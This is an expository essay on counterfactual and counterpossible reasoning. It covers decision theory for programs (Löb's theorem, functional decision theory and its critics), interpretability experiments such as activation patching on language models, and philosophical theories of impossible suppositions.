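5. A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true. These steps rely only on the code, so the program's own system can prove this much.
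6. By Löb's theorem, $P$ has a proof. The program finds it and returns 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though it contains no mistake. Since the program never returns 10, every statement of the form "if it returns 10, it gets $x$" is true, whether $x$ is 0, 10 or a million. We saw the same problem when observations of a system only along the line $y=2x$ fitted three formulas that disagreed everywhere else. The truth of a material conditional depends only on what actually happens, but the program has to work out what would happen if it returned another answer. Searching for longer makes the problem worse, because only a long search finds the spurious proof.

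The program's rule may look rigged, since it returns 5 if it finds a proof and 10 if it does not. Suppose it instead accepts the first proof it finds about what both choices yield, and takes the better one. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10 dollars, because it can easily prove that it gets whatever it returns. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the program's surroundings become more complicated. If the money comes from a machine that pays out in the same way but has a million lines of code, the spurious proof may well be the shortest.

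Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that avoids the trap by starting from the best outcome. It looks for a proof that one of the choices yields 10 dollars, then for a proof that one yields 5, and returns the first choice for which it finds one. Suppose that, when looking for 10 dollars, it tries the choice 5 first. If it could prove that it will not return 5, it could also prove "if I return 5, I get 10". It would then return 5, contradicting the first proof. So if its proofs are sound, it finds no proof that returning 5 yields 10 dollars, goes on to the other choice and takes the 10 dollars.

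This works only for outcomes that have a proof, and the procedure must determine whether a proof of any length exists, which no real computer can do. The procedure can also give wrong answers about other programs. Suppose a program can return High, Medium or Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1, and its code always returns Low. Because it provably never returns Medium, there is a proof that if it returns Medium, it gets 3, and the procedure may name Medium as the program's best choice. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether such a program is an agent at all, or a rock with "Low" written on it.

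### Random choices and forced surprises

Making a program slightly uncertain of its own choice, on the grounds that its hardware might fail, often doesn't help it judge what would happen if it chose differently. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, imagine an agent choosing between 1 dollar and 100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it otherwise would, and it then needs a check-up that costs 1,000 dollars. If the agent always takes the 1 dollar unless a ray hits it, it takes the 100 dollars only when it also needs the check-up, and so ends up 900 dollars poorer. An agent that relies on conditional probabilities will therefore keep taking the 1 dollar, and its past results will seem to support that choice.

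Another remedy is to make the program occasionally choose at random. If it does so in 1 round out of 100, then over 10,000 rounds it will take each sum about 50 times this way and learn that taking 10 dollars yields 10 dollars. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the program must not be able to predict which rounds will be random. If it can, it may treat them as a special case and learn nothing from them about the other rounds.

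Even unpredictable exploration shows only what happens when the program acts unpredictably. Suppose the program applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A single random theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer could not foresee it or dismisses it as a rare accident. If the program learned from this that stealing is profitable and stole regularly, it would never get the job. We saw the same mistake in the apple market, where buyers' response to an occasional frost was a poor guide to their response to a permanent tax.

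A third remedy requires the program to make a choice at once if it ever finds a proof that it will not make that choice. A program whose proofs are sound can then never find such a proof, because finding one would make its conclusion false. This blocks the spurious argument about the 10 dollars.

This rule also fails because of Löb's theorem, as a puzzle called Troll Bridge shows. A program can cross a bridge and get 10 dollars, or stay put and get nothing. If the program crosses only because it has proved that it would not, a troll will blow up the bridge and the program will lose 10 dollars. Suppose there is a proof of "if the program crosses, it loses 10 dollars". A program that had found this proof would cross only if the rule forced it to. The troll would then blow up the bridge, and the program would lose 10 dollars. So a proof of the sentence would make it true, and by Löb's theorem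 the sentence has a proof. The program therefore stays put, although a program that simply walked across would be safe.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares propose letting the program suppose that it returns a different answer, even though this is impossible. They treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes the agent's beliefs and observations and returns a choice. The agent asks which output of this function would lead to the best outcome. When it supposes a different output, it also supposes changes in whatever depends on the function, such as the behaviour of a copy or the forecast of a good predictor. They call this connection subjunctive dependence. For example, two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function, although neither affects the other.

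Soares and Fallenstein's example of two identical programs clearly shows the difference from causal decision theory. Each program can cooperate or defect, and the table gives the first program's payoff.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Program cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Program defects | 3 | 1 |

If we hold the copy's choice fixed, defecting is better by 1. But the two programs run the same code on the same input, so if one defects, so does the other. Switching from cooperation to defection therefore changes the payoff by +1 directly and by −2 through the copy, for a total of −1. We combined the effects of the floor and the garden in the same way to get the price of a larger house. Causal decision theory uses only the direct effect, while functional decision theory uses the total. The house was easier because everyone agrees that a bigger floor leaves less garden, whereas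 a causal decision theorist denies that one program's choice affects its copy.

Yudkowsky and Soares write the theory as

$$\text{FDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;E\big(V\mid do(\text{FDT}(\underline P,\underline G,\underline x)=a)\big).$$

Here $P$ stands for the agent's probabilities, $x$ for what it has observed, $V$ for the value of the outcome and $G$ for a diagram of what depends on what. The operator $do$ marks an intervention, like Gallow's on Ted's choice, and "argmax" picks the choice $a$ with the highest expected value $E$. Causal decision theory uses almost the same formula but intervenes on the agent's physical act. Functional decision theory intervenes on the output of the function, so the function's name appears on both sides. The agent can have a variable for its output without yet knowing the value, so this isn't circular. The underlines show that the variable's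 name contains the agent's beliefs, diagram and observations.

In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, supposing that the function returns "one box" makes the opaque box 99 per cent likely to be full, and supposing that it returns "both boxes" makes it 1 per cent likely. Under functional decision theory, one box is therefore worth 990,000 dollars and both are worth 11,000, just as in evidential decision theory, so the agent takes one box. The two theories disagree in other cases, including a standard example in which a lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares choose the numbers so that evidential decision theory again gives 990,000 for not smoking and 11,000 for smoking. Functional decision theory recommends smoking, because the lesion does not calculate or predict anybody's decision,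 so supposing a different decision does not change whether the agent has the lesion.

All of this depends on the diagram $G$, which must show how other things would change if a mathematical function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such counterpossibles, and call this the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. Methods for learning about causes from experiments are well developed, but there are no comparable methods for learning what depends on a function's output. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), a later defence of the theory, also concedes that the theory needs a better account of counterpossibles to succeed.

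Yudkowsky and Soares find it reassuring that mathematicians can easily reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But those mathematicians don't know whether the supposition is impossible, and they usually stop asking what would follow from it once someone proves the conjecture. A program that has already worked out what its code returns is like a mathematician who has seen the proof.

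### Objections from Schwarz and MacAskill

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He says that we have no good models for supposing something impossible. Mathematicians usually do this to derive a contradiction, from which everything follows. By that reasoning, if a program that in fact takes one box had taken both, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

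He also asks how far the supposed change should spread. A decision function answers many problems, so supposing that it had returned something else here leaves open whether it would still return its actual answers elsewhere. If it would not, the theory could recommend a choice because of its advantages in a completely different problem.

The change can also spread into the past. In Schwarz's example, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He is 95 per cent sure that his father faced exactly the same choice and used the same decision function. Suppose that a happy life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 10 and never existing 0. If the function returned "no children", he would have only a 5 per cent chance of existing, which is worth $0.05\times100=5$. If it returned "children", he would exist and be miserable, which is worth 10. Functional decision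 theory therefore tells him to have children. Causal decision theory tells him not to, because he already exists and is choosing between a life worth 100 and one worth 10.

Yudkowsky and Soares argued that causal decision theory also supposes the impossible, because it requires us to imagine an agent acting differently while its decision function stays the same, as if a working calculator showed 3159 for a sum that is still 7336. Schwarz replies that causal decision theorists don't suppose this, since if you had taken one box, your decision function would have returned "one box". His reply seems right for the theories we have looked at. On Lewis's account, Ted's neuron misfires before he decides, so his deliberation and his act still agree. For a program, though, the misfire would mean either that the computer made a mistake or that it was running different code.

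MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects to the theory's advice in a case where you must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs 100 dollars. The left-hand box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you to death if you take it. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right-hand box. According to functional decision theory, you should take the left-hand box, because if your decision function returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb there, and you would save 100 dollars.

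If you choose a policy in advance, even valuing your life at a trillion dollars, you would lose a trillionth of a dollar on average by going left, compared with 100 dollars by going right. But those averages no longer matter to a person looking at the bomb. MacAskill thinks that when you are certain of each choice's outcome, you should choose the better one. The supposition that makes going left look good contradicts both what you can see and what your function returns.

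MacAskill uses two calculators to raise a more basic problem. One is ordinary, and the other, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none and no sign where ours shows a minus. If people there read the sign as we do, the second calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign. If they use a minus sign to mark positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm as ours and only the notation differs. MacAskill concludes that no physical fact settles which algorithm a machine is running. In that case, no fact settles whether a predictor runs the same algorithm as you do, and the theory's advice depends on whether it does.

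This objection is weaker for two copies of one file on two identical computers, where only a very strained reading would make the algorithms differ, and much stronger for predictors who don't copy anything. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor looks only at nationality. She is not running your decision function, so the theory presumably treats her forecasts like the lesion and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill points out that most ways of predicting people are like this, and that the advice must change suddenly somewhere between a crude rule of thumb and a full simulation. He writes that functional decision theory is more a "promissory note" than a new decision theory until it has an account of the counterfactuals.

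### Kocurek's two readings

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), prefers causal decision theory but argues that counterpossibles are less of a problem for functional decision theory than both sides think. He says most agents do not need counterpossibles.

His argument depends on an ambiguity in the phrase "the agent's algorithm". The phrase can mean whichever algorithm the agent has in a given circumstance (the *de dicto* reading) or the particular function that the agent actually has (the *de re* reading). The phrase "the number of planets" has the same ambiguity. There are eight planets, and eight cannot be odd, but the number of planets could easily have been odd, because there might have been nine. The description can fit different numbers in different circumstances, whereas the name "eight" always stands for the same number.

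Suppose an agent does not know whether it runs code F, which takes one box, or code G, which takes both. On the *de dicto* reading, "if my algorithm returned 'one box'" means "if I ran F", which is possible. The predictor would have studied F and would very probably have filled the box, so one box is worth 990,000 dollars, as before. On the *de re* reading, an agent that in fact runs G has to suppose that G returns "one box", which is a contradiction. Kocurek argues that the *de dicto* reading is enough to give the verdicts that the theory's defenders want in its standard examples. This reading also suits human beings, who have little idea what algorithm they use, if they use one at all.

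The two readings come to the same thing, given some modest further assumptions, for an agent that satisfies a condition he calls Counterfactual Robustness. If $f$ is the function that the agent actually runs, and $\|$ means "on the supposition that", the condition is

$$P(\text{I run }f\;\|\;\text{my algorithm returns }a)=P(\text{I run }f\;\|\;f\text{ returns }a)=1.$$

The condition is that the agent is certain it would still be running $f$ whatever its algorithm returned. Kocurek thinks that few people satisfy it. Someone might satisfy it after years of therapy, after a series of brain scans, or after becoming so convinced of a decision theory that they would follow it whatever it recommended. He thinks the condition is more reasonable for an artificial agent that can read its own source code.

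But a program that has read its code and knows it runs G can still suppose that it runs F, just as Ted can suppose that he stayed on the sofa when he knows he went to the fridge. The contradiction appears only if the program keeps G fixed while it supposes a different answer. Schwarz had already asked why Yudkowsky and Soares hold the agent's code fixed, when they could let the agent suppose that it is the kind of agent who makes the other choice.

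For agents that do keep their code fixed, Kocurek answers two worries about counterpossibles. One is Schwarz's objection that an impossible supposition makes the agent's probabilities incoherent. If the agent supposes that a program both returns 5 and does not return 5, each statement has a probability of 1, but the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. Kocurek distinguishes the agent's "not" from the theorist's. During the supposition, the agent may use "not" in an unusual way that makes both statements true. The theorist describing the agent still uses "not" in the ordinary way, and in the theorist's language the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

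This leads to Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak's more general idea that when people suppose something impossible, they change what some of their words mean. For example, someone who supposes that 7 + 1 = 10 can be reading the numerals in base eight, where "10" stands for eight. The sentence is then true, and it follows that 7 + 2 = 11. This changes how we read the symbols but leaves arithmetic as it is.

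This is harder to apply to the predictor. If a program reinterprets the name "G" to stand for F, then "G returns 'one box'" becomes true. But we still have to decide whether the predictor's notes about "G" are now about F as well. The box is full if they are and empty if they are not. Kocurek accepts that only some reinterpretations are reasonable, that context determines which, and that the problem therefore "lingers".

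The other worry is how an agent could learn what depends on the output of a function. Kocurek doubts that one diagram will suit every problem. He suggests training artificial agents on a range of typical situations so that they learn which diagrams lead to the best results, though he would prefer a proper account of how to assign the probabilities. Such training could produce a program that takes one box, because programs that do so get richer. But it would not settle the dispute. Causal decision theorists agree that these programs get richer, and deny only that any of them would have been poorer if it had taken both boxes.

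### Other ways to vary the answer

Several methods avoid supposing that a fixed piece of code returns something else, and they are easiest to compare in one example. A program in Newcomb's problem takes both boxes. The predictor has read its code and never makes mistakes, so the opaque box is empty. How many dollars would the program have got if it had taken only the opaque box?

| Approach | What varies | What stays fixed | Winnings with one box |
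|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | The program's act | The contents of the box | 0 |
| Functional decision theory | The output of the code, and the prediction | The code itself | 1,000,000 |
| Material conditional | Nothing | Every fact | Any sum at all |
| Different code | The code and how it came to be written | Logic and the predictor's skill | 1,000,000 |
| Consistent different past | The past, as far as necessary | Logic and the rest of the problem | 1,000,000 |

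Someone who relies on material conditionals denies that there is any fact about what would have happened. While the program is still working out its answer, it has not ruled out either choice, and it can compare what it is able to prove about each. Once it has proved that it took both boxes, every sentence beginning "if I took one box" is trivially true, because it did not take one box. This approach never supposes anything false, but it failed with the 5 and 10 dollars, where the program concluded too early what it would choose. It also makes it hard for one agent to criticise another, because a faster computer that has already worked out what the program will do has no basis for judging that the other choice would have been better.

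If the program supposes that its code was different, it reasons that had it taken one box, it would have been a different program. Its programmers would have written different code, and it would have found that code when it read its own source. In the 5 and 10 dollar case, a program whose code takes the 5 supposes that its code took the 10, and gets the right answer. This is how Dorr treats Ted. Logic stays the same, as the laws of nature did for Ted, and the past changes to allow a different choice.

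Yudkowsky and Soares considered a version of this idea and rejected it because the predictor studied the program's actual code. If we imagine the program running different code while the predictor still studies the old code, the prediction no longer matches the choice. To make them match, we would have to suppose that the old code behaves like the new code, which is the impossible supposition again. This objection works if we swap the code just before the choice, but not if the program had the different code from the start, because the predictor would then have read that code.

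Changing the history has its own danger, since other things may change with it. Suppose that a program has taken 10 dollars in a thousand rounds, and now wonders what it would get by taking the 5. It has to imagine programmers who wrote code that takes the smaller sum in round 1,001. They may have been careless, or they may have known that this round was special. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they knew of a prize of 100 dollars for taking the 5, the smaller sum is worth

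$$0.9\times5+0.1\times100=14.5$$

dollars, and the program takes it. Nothing in its actual situation suggests that there is a prize. The Rolex buyer made a similar mistake by treating a purchase as a sign of wealth.

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong explains why inconsistent suppositions often work. Suppose that a person who defects had cooperated. Up to the last moment they are the sort of person who defects, and then they suddenly cooperate. According to Leong, this is a convenient approximation to a consistent story in which they were a different sort of person all along. Telling the consistent story in full would take a lot of work and usually lead to the same result. We made a similar point about Ted's beer, which is in the fridge at half-time whether a neuron misfires or the year 1900 was slightly different.

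The approximation fails when the consistent story would have changed something that affects the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, a program that takes one box instead of two must have had a different past, and the predictor based her decision on that past. We therefore cannot change the choice and leave the box's contents as they were. In physics and economics, we could often make the error from an inconsistent step as small as we liked by considering a smaller change. Here the program takes either one box or two, so we cannot make the change smaller.

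Leong proposes building the consistent stories by forgetting. The program with the 5 and 10 dollars should forget everything about itself except that it takes the 5 with some probability $p$ and the 10 otherwise. Its expected winnings are then

$$5p+10(1-p)=10-5p,$$

which is greatest when $p$ is zero. The program takes the 10 dollars, with no random exploration and no impossible supposition.

In other problems it is harder to know what to forget. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor never errs. A program that sees the million dollars can take only one box, so Leong makes this a real choice by having the program forget that the box is full. If we treated MacAskill's case the same way, the program would forget that it can see the bomb, and would take the left-hand box. If it remembered the bomb, it would pay the 100 dollars. Leong describes the method as informal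 and leaves open when the right information to erase can be found.

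## A neural network forced into states it would not reach

A program that reasons about its own output has to suppose that its code returns something it does not return. A researcher studying the program from outside can instead stop the computation halfway, overwrite a number and let the program continue. Even if no input would produce that state, the researcher doesn't have to imagine what happens next, because the computer calculates it. It remains unclear whether the result is any guide to how the program works when nobody interferes.

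Researchers often do this with language models. A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Given a text, the model scores every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The numbers the units pass from layer to layer are called activations.

### Does the same prompt give the same answer?

The program usually turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature $T$, the probability of a token with score $s$ is proportional to $e^{s/T}$. If only two tokens are available, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73 per cent at temperature 1 and 88 per cent at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the program always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always give the same answer.

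In practice, a model run at temperature 0 often gives different answers to the same prompt. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

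The differences come from rounding. If a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. A tiny difference in a score can then change which token scores highest, and every later token may change too. He rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The rewrite slowed the work, which took 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test on a smaller model.

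So the server was deterministic, in that the same complete set of requests would always have produced the same answers. A user who knows only their own prompt can't predict the answer because it also depends on other people's requests. Eagle made a similar point about physics, where the state of a small region is not enough, given the laws, to determine what happens later. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors can also change answers at temperature 0, especially in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can alter a long chain of thought.

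### Changes a researcher can make

If we have controlled all this and the model gives one answer to each prompt, we can ask what it would have answered if something had been different. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) writes changes to inputs, activations and weights all as $do(v=v')$, the same operator that functional decision theory applies to an agent's output. This notation is convenient, but it doesn't show that these changes differ in how far they take the model from anything it would normally do.

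| Change | Could a real input produce the new state? |
|---|---|
| A different prompt | Yes |
| A different random draw | Yes, since we could type the resulting text as a prompt |
| An activation copied from another run | Each part could occur, but often not the combination |
| An activation set to its average | Often not |
| An activation set to zero | Often not |

Researchers call the third change activation patching and the last two ablation. Ablation can produce an impossible state. For example, suppose a unit is always +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. If the two are equally common, the unit's average is 0, so both kinds of ablation set it to 0, a value it never has.

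Copying is less drastic, and if we copy everything that the later layers use, the rest of the run is the same as the other prompt's run. Copying only a part can produce a state that the network would not reach. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a circle. Suppose that the values of two units, plotted as a point, always lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). If we copy the first unit's value from the first prompt into the second, we get (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. Grant and colleagues prove that copying is certain to stay within the natural range only if every combination of natural values is natural. The floor and garden of our house fail this condition because they share a plot.

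Copying an activation also resembles Lewis's small miracle, because it breaks the program's rules at a single point in the run. Changing the prompt is more like Dorr's different past.

### The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain patching with an example about two landmarks. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find out which part of the model supplies the city, we run the model on the first prompt and store the activation of one part. We then run the model on the second prompt, but replace that part's activation with the stored one.

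Suppose that the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −4 on the Colosseum prompt. With the copied activation, the Colosseum prompt gives 2, so the model now answers "Paris". A measure that *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses for multiple-choice questions tells us how much of the difference the copy restored:

$$\frac{\text{patched}-\text{Colosseum}}{\text{Eiffel}-\text{Colosseum}}=\frac{2-(-4)}{4-(-4)}=0.75.$$

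This result suggests that this part of the model carries most of the information about the city, but something may have gone wrong even when the model gives the answer we expected. The problem is easier to notice when the answer is unexpected. In a few of the patching runs in *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), the model ended up in a third state that belonged to neither input, as if it had answered "Madrid".

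### The right answer by the wrong route

Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network in which this happens. It has three hidden units and simply copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

$$(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,0,x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3=x.$$

The third unit carries the signal. The first unit also holds $x$ but does not affect the output, and the second could change the output but is always zero.

We now run the network on the input 1 and copy in activations from a run on the input 5. If we copy the third unit, the hidden values become (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5. If we copy only the sum of the first two units, keeping their difference and the third unit unchanged, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is $2\times2+1$, which is also 5.

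No input produces either of these states. The first is harmless because it is wrong only in the value of a unit that doesn't affect the output. The second produces the expected answer by switching on a unit that is never on in a real run, so it is misleading as evidence of how the network normally works.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in a real model, GPT-2 Small. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, which the model correctly completes with "Mary". Earlier research had traced how the model passes on which name came first, and found that one block of units in layer 8 contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues searched that block with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction (a weighted combination of units) until copying the activation along it changes the answer as intended. They also searched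 the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

The table shows how far copying reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Above 100 per cent, the model prefers "John" on average.

| What they copied | Block in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, minus the part that the relevant later units ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
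| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three copies have much the same effect. In the block, copying one direction works far better than copying everything, which would be strange if the block carried the information. The search even found a direction with a stronger effect after the block's weights had been replaced with random numbers, so it can succeed even where training has stored no information.

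Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The direction in the block changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, and they took this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of the model contribute to the answer, so three parts with an effect of this size would be enough to change it.

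Wu and colleagues also showed that the test in the second row of the table can reject a sound direction. In the tiny network, if we take the third unit's direction, remove the part that doesn't affect the output and copy along what is left, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The misleading direction gives 2.6, so the sound one looks worse. If we stretch what is left back to a length of one before copying, both give 5 and the test can't tell them apart. Makelov and colleagues say that the distinction is artificial in this network, because describing the same hidden layer in rotated coordinates could swap the two directions' roles. Their case for an illusion therefore rests on GPT-2, where the comparison with copying the whole block does not depend on this test.

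### Activations outside the natural range

Grant and colleagues tested how often three common methods push a model outside its natural range, using models of the Llama family with 7 or 8 billion weights. The first method adds the average difference in activations between two kinds of prompt, the second replaces an activation with a second network's reconstruction of it, and the third is distributed alignment search. With all three, the changed activations differed from natural ones by more than natural activations differ among themselves.

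This need not matter if the difference does not affect later layers. Grant and colleagues call a change pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in natural runs. They built a small network that sorts four inputs into two classes, A and B, where a positive score means A. Adding the average difference between the classes to the two B inputs gives both a positive score, which is the intended result. But one of those scores comes entirely from a unit that stays at zero for all four natural inputs.

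A hidden pathway can also have effects that do not show up in the experiment. In an extended version of this network, a signal from elsewhere with a strength of 0.8 is too weak to change the answer in any natural run. After the patch, the same signal changes the answer to a third class, C. A researcher who tested the patch only when this signal was absent would see nothing wrong.

Staying within the natural range does not guarantee a sound result either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes directions that link two unrelated things a model represents. In pythia-1b, the search found one that makes the gender of a singular subject control whether the verb is singular or plural, as if English had the rule "the man is" but "the woman are". The model has no such rule. It represents gender and has a separate direction that controls the verb, and the search joined the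 two. The paper proves that if one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output, some invertible linear transformation will always connect them, whether or not the model does.

Their other example is more believable than the rule about women and verbs. We carry a one in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29. If Llama3.1-8b stores the carried digit somewhere, copying it from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a direction that produces this kind of change. Yet when they deleted the two dimensions that the search had used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This is not conclusive, because other parts of the model may have compensated. But Sutter and colleagues could also use the carry information to change sums by amounts other than ten, which is unrelated to carrying a one.

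### Testing the remedies

The obvious remedy is to keep changed activations close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues did this in distributed alignment search by adding a penalty that pulls each changed activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-weight model, a light penalty brought changed activations closer to natural ones without making the method less accurate. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the curves that natural ones follow, instead of in a straight line. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that pushing activations harder makes later layers less reliable, which suggests using small changes.

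Other researchers measure and report the distance. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that the changed activations in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction. This is weaker evidence of a small change than it seems, because unchanged activations from different trials were already about as similar to one another. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags activations that are far from the natural range and have a large effect.

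Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance is a good warning sign. They added hidden pathways to four models with between 124 million and 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers did not change, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to find out which successful interventions had depended on them. They ran 1,405,500 interventions.

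Distance from natural activations was a poor guide to whether a success was genuine. A score of 1 meant that a measure separated wrong-route successes from genuine ones perfectly, and 0.5 meant that it did no better than guessing. On a task about "he" and "she", the two simplest measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Wrong-route successes were often closer to natural activations than genuine ones were, perhaps because a small change was enough to activate a planted pathway. The measure that *reward-lens* uses did better in some tests, but its scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.82.

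Their own test repeats the run while holding each unit later in the computation within the range it has in natural runs that end in the same answer. If the model's preference for that answer then largely disappears, the answer depended on unusual activity. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed single units out of range. When every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, like the point (1, 1) outside our circle, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version did better on some tasks, but no version was reliable on all of them.

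Searching for a direction makes the problem worse. On the same task, when distributed alignment search ran on models with planted pathways that pushed units out of range, between 81 and 100 per cent of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to less than 5 per cent, while the search still succeeded in 87 to 89 per cent of cases. But when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions the model actually uses, nearly all of its remaining successes relied on the planted pathways, even with the penalty.

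Planted pathways cannot show how common natural ones are. In models that Liu and Chen had not altered, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions showed the warning sign. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, which showed it in about 30 per cent of successes on a verb task when they excluded the most obvious directions from the search. The low figure is evidence that standard interventions rarely succeed by pushing units out of range. It is only weak evidence about unnatural combinations, because the same check detected at most 2.6 per cent of those that Liu and Chen had planted.

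### What a successful experiment shows

Forcing a network into a state does show what it outputs from that state. Anyone can set the tiny network to (3, 2, 1) and check that it outputs 5. That may be enough for a researcher who only wants to control a model, whichever pathway produces the effect. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network outputs 5 for the input 5 *because* of its second unit.

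A claim about the mechanism behind a choice has to fit runs in which nobody interferes. In the tiny network, we can feed in many numbers and see that the second unit never moves. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found that the direction in the residual stream clearly separates ordinary sentences that name Mary first from those that name John first. The parts of the model that steer later parts away from the repeated name write to this direction. This direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 to the one that most affects which name later parts attend to, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. Patching led them to a claim about how GPT-2 arrives at "Mary", and they could check much of it on sentences the model read without interference.

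## Which tests separate the sound fictions from the unsound

Some impossible suppositions in physics and economics lead to correct results and others do not. The most widely accepted theory of counterfactuals can't explain the difference, because it makes every counterpossible (a counterfactual with an impossible supposition) true, whether or not its conclusion is correct.

### Are all counterpossibles true?

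David Lewis's theory of closest possible worlds, like the one Robert Stalnaker published in 1968, makes every counterpossible trivially true. If A is impossible, it holds in no possible world, so no possible world can be an exception to "if A were so, B would be so". Similarly, standard logic makes both "every unicorn is gentle" and "every unicorn is a fish" true because there are no unicorns.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson (not Sandgren's co-author) defends the view that a counterfactual is true whenever its supposition is impossible, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. Whales are mammals by nature, so presumably they could not have been fish. "If whales were fish, they would behave differently" and "if whales were fish, they would behave just as they do" seem to conflict, but on this theory both are true.

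Williamson assumes that the truth of a counterfactual "if A, then B" depends only on which worlds make A true and which of those also make B true. If A is impossible, there are no worlds of either sort, whatever B is. So "if A, then B" must have the same truth value as "if A, then A", which is obviously true.

Williamson thinks counterpossibles can be informative, although some philosophers conclude that they cannot. For example, if someone wonders whether Plato and Socrates were the same man, a trusted friend could let them know that they were not by saying, "If Plato had been Socrates, 2 + 2 would have been 5."

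The friend's remark is informative only because it shows that the supposition is impossible. The valuer already knows that the floor can't grow on a fixed plot while the garden stays the same size. She wants to know whether to use 3,000 or 4,000 euros in her calculation. If the counterpossible is true with either figure, its truth doesn't help her choose between them.

Daniel Nolan proposed a different theory in 1997, which adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. In his best-known example, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes secretly squares the circle, a geometrical construction that mathematicians have since proved impossible. In the closest impossible worlds where Hobbes succeeds, sick children in the mountains of South America presumably know nothing about it, so "they would have cared" is false and "they would not have cared" is true.

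### Evidence from science

Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, supports Nolan's side with an example from the theory of computation. A problem is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly in a finite number of steps. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that the validity of sentences of logic is undecidable. Whether a program will eventually halt and whether a sentence of arithmetic is true are also undecidable. Yet textbooks compare these problems by asking which others we could decide if we could decide one of them. If validity were decidable, for example, halting would be too, but arithmetical truth would not.

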